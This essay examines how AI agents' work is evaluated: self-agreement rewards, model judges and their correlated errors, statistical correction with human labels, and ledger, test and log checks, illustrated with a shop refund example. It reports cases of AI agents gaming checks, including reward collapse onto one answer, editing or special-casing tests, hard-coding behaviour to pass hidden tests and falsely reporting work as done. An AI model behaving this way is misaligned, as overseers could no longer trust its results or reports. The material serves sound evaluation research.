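Some methods reward agreement between answers instead of having a judge read the work. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. An answer earned 1 point if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This is still circular, because the model's own answers determine what counts as correct.

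The method worked surprisingly well at first. Performance on separate test problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of three training sets it matched the performance from training on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns full reward because 32 identical answers always agree, and the model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell.

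A collapse like this may be hard to notice from a model's performance on other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after models trained on majority votes had collapsed in mathematics, they performed about as well as before on coding and general-knowledge tests. Their reasoning remained largely orderly, but they inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end.

### When self-generated rewards help

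The early gains and the later failures come from the same process, which Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse mathematically. Take a customer whose parcel arrived late and who is owed a refund. Suppose the assistant refuses in 70% of its attempts and pays in 30%, and an attempt's reward is the chance that another attempt agrees with it. A refusal earns 0.7 and a refund 0.3, and the average reward is

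0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more common, so it reinforces the wrong refusal, whose reward is 0.12 above average, and discourages the refund, whose reward is 0.28 below. If the assistant had granted the refund in 70% of its attempts, training would have reinforced the correct decision. Rewarding agreement therefore helps when a model is usually right but inconsistent, and does harm when most of its attempts share a mistake, as they do here with the misreading of "30 days".

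*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards of this type, some based on agreement and others on the model's confidence. All of them sharpened the model's existing preferences, and in every case results rose and then fell. When they fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices.

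Developers can try to delay the fall by rewarding variety. Hwang and Hwang prove that a reward for variety that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but cannot make it more common than a wrong majority answer. In their test on 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was correct. It also made a single attempt less likely to be correct, so it would be a poor choice for a shop that makes one decision per customer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that intervene before a wrong majority takes hold, but notes that their reward still depends on the model's own answers.

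Small training sets are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems, it soon settled on one answer to each. The reward then did little to change the model further, and accuracy stayed high. They also found that small sets prevented collapse even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every problem. A small set limits how far the damage spreads, though it doesn't correct the wrong answers.

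Rewards may also stay useful for longer when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. On tasks of this kind, He and colleagues tried a form of self-verification and saw continued improvement without the usual collapse, though they call the evidence preliminary. Agents that act over many steps may need more than good self-judgement to improve. In *S3Gym* (2026), agents scored their own actions and learned from the results, but those whose scores agreed more closely with the environment's rewards did not improve more (the correlation was weakly negative, at −0.23).

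Shafayat and colleagues avoided or delayed the collapse on their large training set in three ways. The first was to take the majority answers once from the original model and never update them, which kept training stable with similar results. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the failure. The model could select these problems itself by how often its answers agreed. The third was to stop training at peak performance, which required true answers for 1% of the problems, or about 170.

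## How far a different or better-calibrated judge helps

Developers who want to keep a model as judge can make it more independent of the generator, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, or they can use human labels to measure the judge's errors and adjust the score accordingly.

### A fresh context and a separate evaluator

The easiest change is to start the judge in a new conversation. This removes errors that come from shared history, such as the inflated essay scores that Pan and colleagues found when author and judge had read the same exchanges. But the model is the same, so the refund judge still counts the 30 days from the order date.

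Developers can also give the fresh judge its own instructions and tell it to be sceptical. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building websites and applications this way. When Claude assessed its own designs, it had confidently praised work that a person would call mediocre. The engineer therefore had one agent generate the work and another, the evaluator, grade it against written criteria and send back a critique. For applications, the evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser and sent the work back if it scored below the threshold on any criterion.

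Using a separate evaluator did not by itself make the grading strict. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then judged them minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to prevent them. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable. According to the account, making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

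The tuned evaluator caught serious faults in a music-production program, reporting that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. In an earlier project, a tool for making video games, it missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

The account also compares two versions of the game tool. An agent working alone built one where the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version worked, at more than 20 times the cost. But the full system also had a planner, which expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The bugs listed in the evaluator's logs are better evidence of its contribution.

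The evaluator was still Claude, so this was still self-grading. Before each stage of the game project, the two agents agreed on what would count as finished. If both had misunderstood the request in the same way, the criteria would have included the misunderstanding.

A sceptical judge may also detect a fault but score it as a strength. Wahi describes a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. His judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Telling such a judge to look harder would not help, because its review had already covered the error handling.

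### A judge from another developer

An unrelated judge isn't grading its own writing, so it can't recognise and favour it, and it is less likely to find the style familiar. It may still make the same mistakes as the generator.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

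Models can easily share more errors than random choice would produce, since some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But the reason for a shared error makes little difference when a model is the judge. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so this judge approved a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

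Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. The adjustment matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

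Nine judges then marked free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models may also be more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, and a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. The control is imperfect because they measured accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

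Both studies used models that are now old, but Li's more recent work on 35 coding agents suggests a related problem. Three judges, two from OpenAI and one from Google, read each patch and decided whether it solved the problem, and Li checked their decisions against software tests. For the typical agent, the judges approved 66%, 66% and 40% of failed patches. All three approved a larger share of failures from the stronger agents, even when Li compared failures on the same task (the average correlation with success rate was 0.82). Li compared different agents and did not track one as it improved, but a shop whose assistant improves still should not assume that an outside judge's false approval rate will stay the same.

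### Panels and correlated errors

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each approve 30% of wrong outputs, and the shop accepts a decision only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, they jointly approve 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong outputs. If they err on exactly the same outputs, they approve 30%, and the second judge adds nothing. In general, two judges with the same false approval rate f jointly approve

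f² + r · f(1 − f)

of wrong outputs, where r is the correlation between their verdicts on those outputs. A correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5%, so half of the hoped-for improvement disappears. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good work. If each judge approves 95% of correct decisions, two independent judges jointly approve only about 90%.

A majority vote among independent judges reduces wrong approvals if f, the chance that each judge approves a wrong output, is below one half, and increases them if f is above one half. With f at 0.30, a majority of three judges approves 22% of wrong outputs. With f at 0.75, as it is for the refund judge after the change in tone, the majority approves 84%. At the typical rates in Li's study, a majority of the three judges would approve about 61% of failed patches even if they erred independently, which is more than the strictest judge would approve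 alone.

Votes on answers have a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their shared mistake often won the vote. The study tested models on answering questions rather than judging work, and identifying the best single model requires the correct answers. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, which is closer to judging, three models mostly agreed on forecasts that were wrong.

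Low correlation between judges does not guarantee a good panel either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared two reward models from different families, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both measured quality well, their scores should rise and fall together, so the negative correlation suggests at least one was measuring something else. A useful panel needs judges that generally agree about quality but make mistakes on different outputs.

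Wahi proposes giving each member of a panel a different job. An examiner would list the facts about a piece of code without scoring it, an advocate would argue for the highest score the facts allow, and a challenger would argue against it. An adjudicator would then check the challenger's findings and decide. Some findings would trigger fixed limits. For example, a confirmed critical memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5, however good the advocate's case. Wahi has not tested the design, and he warns that debate can make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

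### Correcting the score with human labels

The second option accepts that the judge makes mistakes and subtracts their average effect. People label a sample of decisions as correct or wrong, and the shop compares the labels with the judge's verdicts. The share of correct decisions that the judge approved estimates s, and the share of wrong ones estimates f. The earlier formula for the pass rate was

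observed = f + (s − f) · q.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives the true success rate:

q = (observed − f) / (s − f).

This works only if the judge approves correct work more often than wrong work. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

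Suppose the shop measured s at 0.95 and f at 0.50 before the assistant changed its tone. The pass rate is now 83%, so the manager calculates

q = (0.83 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 73%.

But the polite refusals have raised f to 0.75. With the new value,

q = (0.83 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 40%,

which is the true rate, unchanged from before. The old correction is worse than none, because the raw pass rates show a false gain of 15 points and the correction increases it to 33. Li proves that this happens in general. When the judge's error rates change, reusing the old ones divides the resulting distortion by the old s − f, here 0.45.

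Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the proportion of correct answers changes, provided the judge treats correct and wrong answers as it did before. A fix to the agent may well break that condition. Across 20 pairs of successive agent versions, Li found that the judges' raw comparisons were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with error rates from the older version raised the average error to 19.5 points, with a large increase for all three judges.

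The correction can also create false confidence in a wrong comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judges to compare two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

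The shop therefore has to measure s and f again after every fix, using decisions made under the new instructions. Regrading a fixed set of old decisions is not enough. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such a set, with fixed human labels, to detect changes in the judge. Because the items stay the same, the scores can change only if the judge does. But as Li points out, the set cannot reveal errors that new outputs cause. For example, a frozen refund judge would grade the old, curt refusals as before while approving 75% of the new, polite ones.

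### How many labels the correction needs

A corrected score needs an interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge as well as about the work. Lee and colleagues start from the approximate variance

Var(q) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of decisions the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct decisions that people labelled. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side, with small adjustments for small samples. Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term, and dividing by (s − f)² makes the interval very wide when the judge is poor.

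Suppose staff label 200 randomly chosen decisions under the new instructions and find 80 correct and 120 wrong. If the shop uses these labels only to measure s and f, the corrected rate is 40% plus or minus about 25 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other decisions. With a judge this poor, the shop gets a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the 80 correct decisions, which gives 40% plus or minus about 7 points.

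Lee and colleagues identify conditions under which the corrected judge gives more reliable estimates than human labels alone. To reduce the labelling needed, they suggest that reviewers first label a small pilot sample, perhaps ten correct and ten wrong answers, then label mostly whichever type contributes more uncertainty. For the refund judge, that would be the wrong decisions.

A method called prediction-powered inference avoids most of this loss by starting from the human count. Fiedler tested a version called PPI++, which estimates

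q = success rate in the labelled sample + λ · (judge's pass rate on other decisions − its pass rate in the labelled sample).

When the judge is uninformative, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the refund example, the judge's verdicts would improve the estimate only about as much as adding 15 human labels to the 200. Li found a similarly small gain in coding work, where adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval for a comparison by 5%.

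PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's biology comparison, but it still estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing judge-based scores report whether they are raw or corrected, the judge's error rates with intervals, and whether those rates come from the system under test. If the judge is poor or its error rates differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better number.

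### Tuning the judge

If a poor judge makes the correction so expensive, it seems sensible to improve the judge first. Wahi tried this with the judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, his team changed its instructions and compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories. His percentages correspond to these counts:

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
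|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasoning before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it didn't alter the rubric's wording. The judge had been giving its score before explaining it. Because a language model writes in order, reasoning that comes after a score can only justify it. Wahi concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than giving it more advice.

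The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Wahi emphasises the gain of five directories over round 5, but the gain over the original rubric is only three. Each figure comes from a single run, and in his experience rerunning an unchanged test moved the result by at most one case. The average error also fell, which supports the finding. However, he did not try the new order with the original rubric.

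Another weakness is that a model, not the engineers, supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The judge's ratings may therefore have moved closer to the labelling model's without moving closer to the engineers'.

Wahi also reports that the judge matched human scores on 80% of a 15-directory tuning set but only 51.9% of all 54 directories, a drop he attributes to overfitting. If the tuning set was the 15 directories that the engineers scored, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the 39 with model-made labels, so differences between the two kinds of label could explain part of the drop.

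### A metric tied to ten reference items

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that self-improving agents usually work towards a fixed measure of success. Zhang and colleagues, whose skill-writing agents learned to game a rubric, let the measure evolve along with the agent. Their system searches for combinations of small detectors, each looking for a particular flaw, that agree with ten fixed reference items. It also uses agreement among detectors on unlabelled outputs, and checks the result against reference items not used in the search.

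The researchers tested the system on writing code, writing database queries and producing reports. Skills developed with the evolved metric improved 88% to 110% as much as those developed by the same process with ground truth or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its reference items, it collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful. Agreement among detectors cannot prevent this by itself, because detectors that never report a flaw always agree.

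Testing a metric on ten items can show that it approves everything, provided some of the ten are bad, but it can't show that the metric's error rate is low. A metric that is wrong 26% of the time would still match all ten about once in 20 tries, and a search that tests many combinations will probably find some that match by luck.

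## Checking whether the task was completed

A shop's payment records show whether it refunded an order. A program can compare those records with what the task required, without a judge's opinion. This check can be wrong, but unlike the refund judge, it won't become more lenient when the assistant refuses more politely.

### Tests, end states and logs

Software fixes are usually checked with two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes them for a benchmark of real programming problems. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. They have to fail at first because a test that already passed can't show that the change solved anything. Tests in the second set pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, so a new failure means the change broke something else. A solution counts only if it passes both sets.

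When a task changes records instead of code, a program can compare the final state of a database or file system with the required state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for simulated customer service at a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent, which must follow a written policy, uses tools to read and change records. The researchers wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy allows only one outcome, then recorded the database changes that produce it.

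In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the return of the bottle is its only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

A good end-state check also covers records that should stay the same. The AppWorld benchmark, which *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares with others, tests for unintended changes as well as completion. Without such a test, an agent could refund the right order, cancel another one by mistake and still pass.

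Agents sometimes report work they never did, and the log of tool calls can confirm whether they took the actions they claim. In Anthropic's refund example, the log must show calls for the identity check mentioned earlier, a refund of no more than 100, and a confirmation. The company advises against requiring an exact sequence of calls because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Log checks work best for steps the policy requires, such as the identity check.

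### One refund from request to ledger entry

Suppose a customer ordered a $60 lamp on 1 March, received it on 8 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. That is 35 days after the order but only 28 days after delivery, so the shop owes the customer $60. A program can check most of the steps the assistant must take to handle this request correctly.

| Step | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund | Dated request with an order number | The order exists and belongs to this customer |
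| The assistant looks up the order | Tool call and its result | The result includes the delivery date |
| The assistant decides that a refund is due | None | None |
| The assistant calls the payment tool | Order number, amount and card | One successful call, for $60 |
| The payment service issues the refund | Ledger entry | One refund of $60 to the original card, with no other changes |
| The assistant replies to the customer | Message | The message contains the amount |

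The ledger entry is the best evidence in the table because the payment service writes it, not the assistant. The program also needs the correct amount, $60, to compare with the entry. In a test, staff work this out beforehand. For a live request, the program can apply a rule that staff wrote from the policy, using the delivery date in the order records. If the assistant counts from the order date instead of the delivery date and refuses the request, the ledger won't have the entry the rule requires, and the check will fail regardless of how the assistant explained its refusal.

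The shop should run tests on a copy of its database and reset the copy before each attempt. Otherwise, a refund left over from the first attempt could make the second one pass. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A language model may handle the same request differently each time, so a single pass could be luck. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, which they call pass^k. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

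pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.9, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while at least one success is almost certain. A developer who can discard failed drafts of a program may care mainly about pass@k, but pass^k is more useful for a shop because its wrong refusals reach customers.

To estimate pass^k without knowing p, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes,

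pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and average the result over the tasks. If six of eight attempts at a task succeed, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 54%.

When the average success rate over many tasks is 90%, pass^8 depends on how the success rate varies from task to task. If repeated attempts at a task are independent, the lowest possible pass^8 is 43%, which occurs only when every task has the same success rate. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80% of the time, pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. If nine tasks in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, pass^8 is 90%.

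Agents' results suggest that some tasks are much harder for them than others. In the τ-bench shop, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts at a task about 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have passed all eight only 2% of the time. In a later test on the same tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts and passed all four attempts 58% of the time, compared with the 39% expected if every task had the same success rate.

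The refund assistant's mistake about dates is an extreme case because it happens every time a parcel arrives late. Repeating those requests would show that the assistant is consistent, but finding the mistake would take an independent check.

### The right end state for the wrong reasons

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may not be enough to show that the agent succeeded. For instance, an agent might return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database exactly as required.

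Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such violations in τ-bench runs by three models. GPT-5 checked each transcript for six kinds of violation, including forbidden actions, misstated policies and invented data. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the recorded successes contained at least one. In the shop setting, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% against 61%. Counting only successes without a violation reversed the order, with Mistral at 16% and Kimi at 27%.

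These figures depend on a model's judgement. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. But checking flagged cases can't show how many violations the judge missed. This is a particular concern for GPT-5, which graded its own transcripts and had the lowest violation rate. The count also treats every violation as equally serious, so misstating a minor rule disqualifies a success just as an unauthorised change to a booking does.

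An agent can also reach the right end state by doing nothing. In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's database comparison for its unambiguous success criteria. The criteria are unambiguous, but on these tasks an agent that crashes without changing the database gets the same result as one that correctly refuses.

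The shop has the same problem if many of its test requests should end in refusal. If 60 out of 100 should, an assistant that refused everybody would score 60%. Reporting the success rate separately for customers who are owed a refund would reveal this, because the assistant would score zero on them. The log check could also require the assistant to look up the order before refusing.

End-state checks sometimes reject good outcomes too. Zhu and colleagues advise test designers to accept every final state that a successful agent could reach, but designers may not think of them all. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned. The benchmark counted this as a failure, and an airline might well count the use of a loophole as one too.

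### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often software maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models and decided whether they would merge (accept) each one into the project. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the changes. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected.

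The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would get 50%. On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

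The 68% approval rate for human work is a rough estimate based on 47 changes, and METR's error margins don't account for that uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Across that range there is still an adjusted gap, but its size varies from roughly 16 to 30 points.

Some rejections concerned style or a project's coding standards. In other cases, the change passed the tests but broke other code or did not solve the original problem. Maintainers' strictness about minor details probably doesn't explain the gap, because METR found similar results when it counted any change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard.

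METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. Better instructions or a round of comments might have fixed many of the faults, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. But agents would also get no review on a team that automatically merged any code that passed the tests.

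An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, shows in more detail what tests can miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of the model's changes by hand for working code, adequate tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and found that none was ready to merge. All four changes that had passed the human-written tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one did not correctly implement the core of the task.

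The tests still measured something useful. METR estimated that the four passing changes would need an average of 26 minutes of repair, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks. Four changes is a very small sample, and METR calls its time estimates rough. Both projects also have strict standards, and a team writing a small internal tool might accept code that falls short of them.

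### Tests that reject correct work

Tests that are too strict can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

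The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description. In one case, the original developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function with a single change, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one.

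The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where over-strict tests are probably more common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. METR's maintainers reviewed a small, non-random set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. The two results are compatible because METR did not choose problems because models repeatedly failed them.

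OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit described earlier found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. OpenAI says much of the problem arose because developers originally wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions, and did not intend them to judge every possible solution.

Checks on numbers can be just as rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, and that some task descriptions were ambiguous. After Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic made these changes together, so the new score does not show how much the grader alone had lowered the original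 one.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Tests can also check too little, which is easy to miss because no failure draws attention to the problem. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect solutions. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors on random inputs, overstated agents' rate of correct code by 31 percentage points because the inputs covered too few cases. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the problem, while OpenAI's automated review gave that label to only 4.1% of the tasks.

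The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and in other cases the model may already have seen the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a setting that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. The model apparently got it from a later release of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

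Agents' own tests often check too little. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programs can reuse. The researchers had 222 hidden tests that operated the table in a web browser. In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests and checked their work with their own. They declared the work finished when 33 to 74 of the 222 tested behaviours were missing or wrong, because their own tests did not cover interactive features. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its existing tests "cover the logic".

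In 12 further runs, the agents could run the hidden tests and see the name of each failure, but not the tests' code. Agents used the tests in 11 of these runs and passed at least 221 each time. But the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the 11 runs, the agent wrote some of the behaviour directly into the page and either left the corresponding part of the library unused or never built it. In one run, the agent produced no library but said in its final report that the work was done.

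Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and running the tests again. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the page could not have been using the library's code to resize columns. In another, where the page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. The study covers two agents and one task, which is too few to tell how common the problem is, but the method is easy to copy. The shop could disable its payment tool and check that the refund tests then fail.

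An agent may also exploit a test it cannot honestly pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written task, and told agents to follow the task. A correct solution then fails, so any pass means that the agent departed from the task to satisfy the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of realistic problems where a single expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that handled the tests as special cases.

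When only one expected result is wrong, an agent may have followed the test instead of the description, so not every pass is an attempt to deceive, though the score is still misleading. Hiding the tests reduced these passes almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary problems. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other exploits. Allowing agents to stop and report a faulty task reduced GPT-5's rate of such passes from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models may have different rates.

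### What a pass and a fail establish

A pass means that the check's conditions were met after that attempt. It is good evidence of correct work only if those conditions cover what the task required and the agent had no easier way to meet them than doing the work correctly.

When a result fails a check, the agent may have made a mistake, or the fault may lie in the test, the task description or the test environment. Anthropic recommends reading the transcripts of failed attempts and keeping a reference solution for each task. The reference solution should be known to pass, which proves that the task is solvable. Anthropic finds that when a strong model fails the same task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

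The earlier formula for the pass rate also applies to these checks. Over-strict tests lower s, the share of correct work that passes, and weak tests raise f, the share of wrong work that passes. A fix can change both rates, particularly if the agent can see the tests while it works. But a person who notices a fault in a test can find and correct the line that caused it, then rerun the test on old attempts. This is much harder to do with a judge's misreading of "30 days".

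Some kinds of quality have no such check because no record contains the right answer. A program can enforce formatting rules, but it can't check whether documentation would help a newcomer or the code will be easy to change next year. In the refund case, it can confirm that the reply mentions $60, but "we cannot refund your $60" would also pass that test. The ledger can't show whether the explanation was clear and considerate, or whether the customer would have preferred a working lamp.

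## Measuring error rates from system logs

The shop needs to know the correct amount to check a refund against the ledger, but it can count software errors without knowing any correct answers. Ordinary software already logs crashes, timeouts and failed calls for every live request, so these counts take little work to collect. However, they don't show whether the assistant decided a request correctly, because it can make a wrong decision without anything breaking.

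### Errors a program can count

*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in a book by Google engineers on keeping large services running, counts a request as failed if it returns an error code, returns a success code with the wrong content, or breaks a commitment such as answering within one second. Software can easily count error codes and slow answers, but finding wrong content requires testing the whole service.

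Counting also needs exact definitions. *ToolMATH* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with many tools, defines a formatting error as a call that breaks the tool's input format or can't be converted to JSON, a standard data format. It defines a repeated call as one that uses the same tool with exactly the same arguments as an earlier call.

| Logged event | What it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
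| Crash | The program stopped before finishing the request | Wrong work that ran to the end |
| Failed tool call | A wrong argument, an outage or a missing permission | A valid call about the wrong order |
| Malformed output | The model did not follow the required format | Wrong values in the right format, such as a refund of $600 instead of $60 |
| Timeout | A step exceeded its time limit | Whether the action went through anyway |
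| Rolled-back change | A person or program found a change bad enough to undo | Bad changes that nobody noticed |
| Repeated attempt | The first attempt did not give the assistant what it needed | Wrong data that the assistant accepted the first time |

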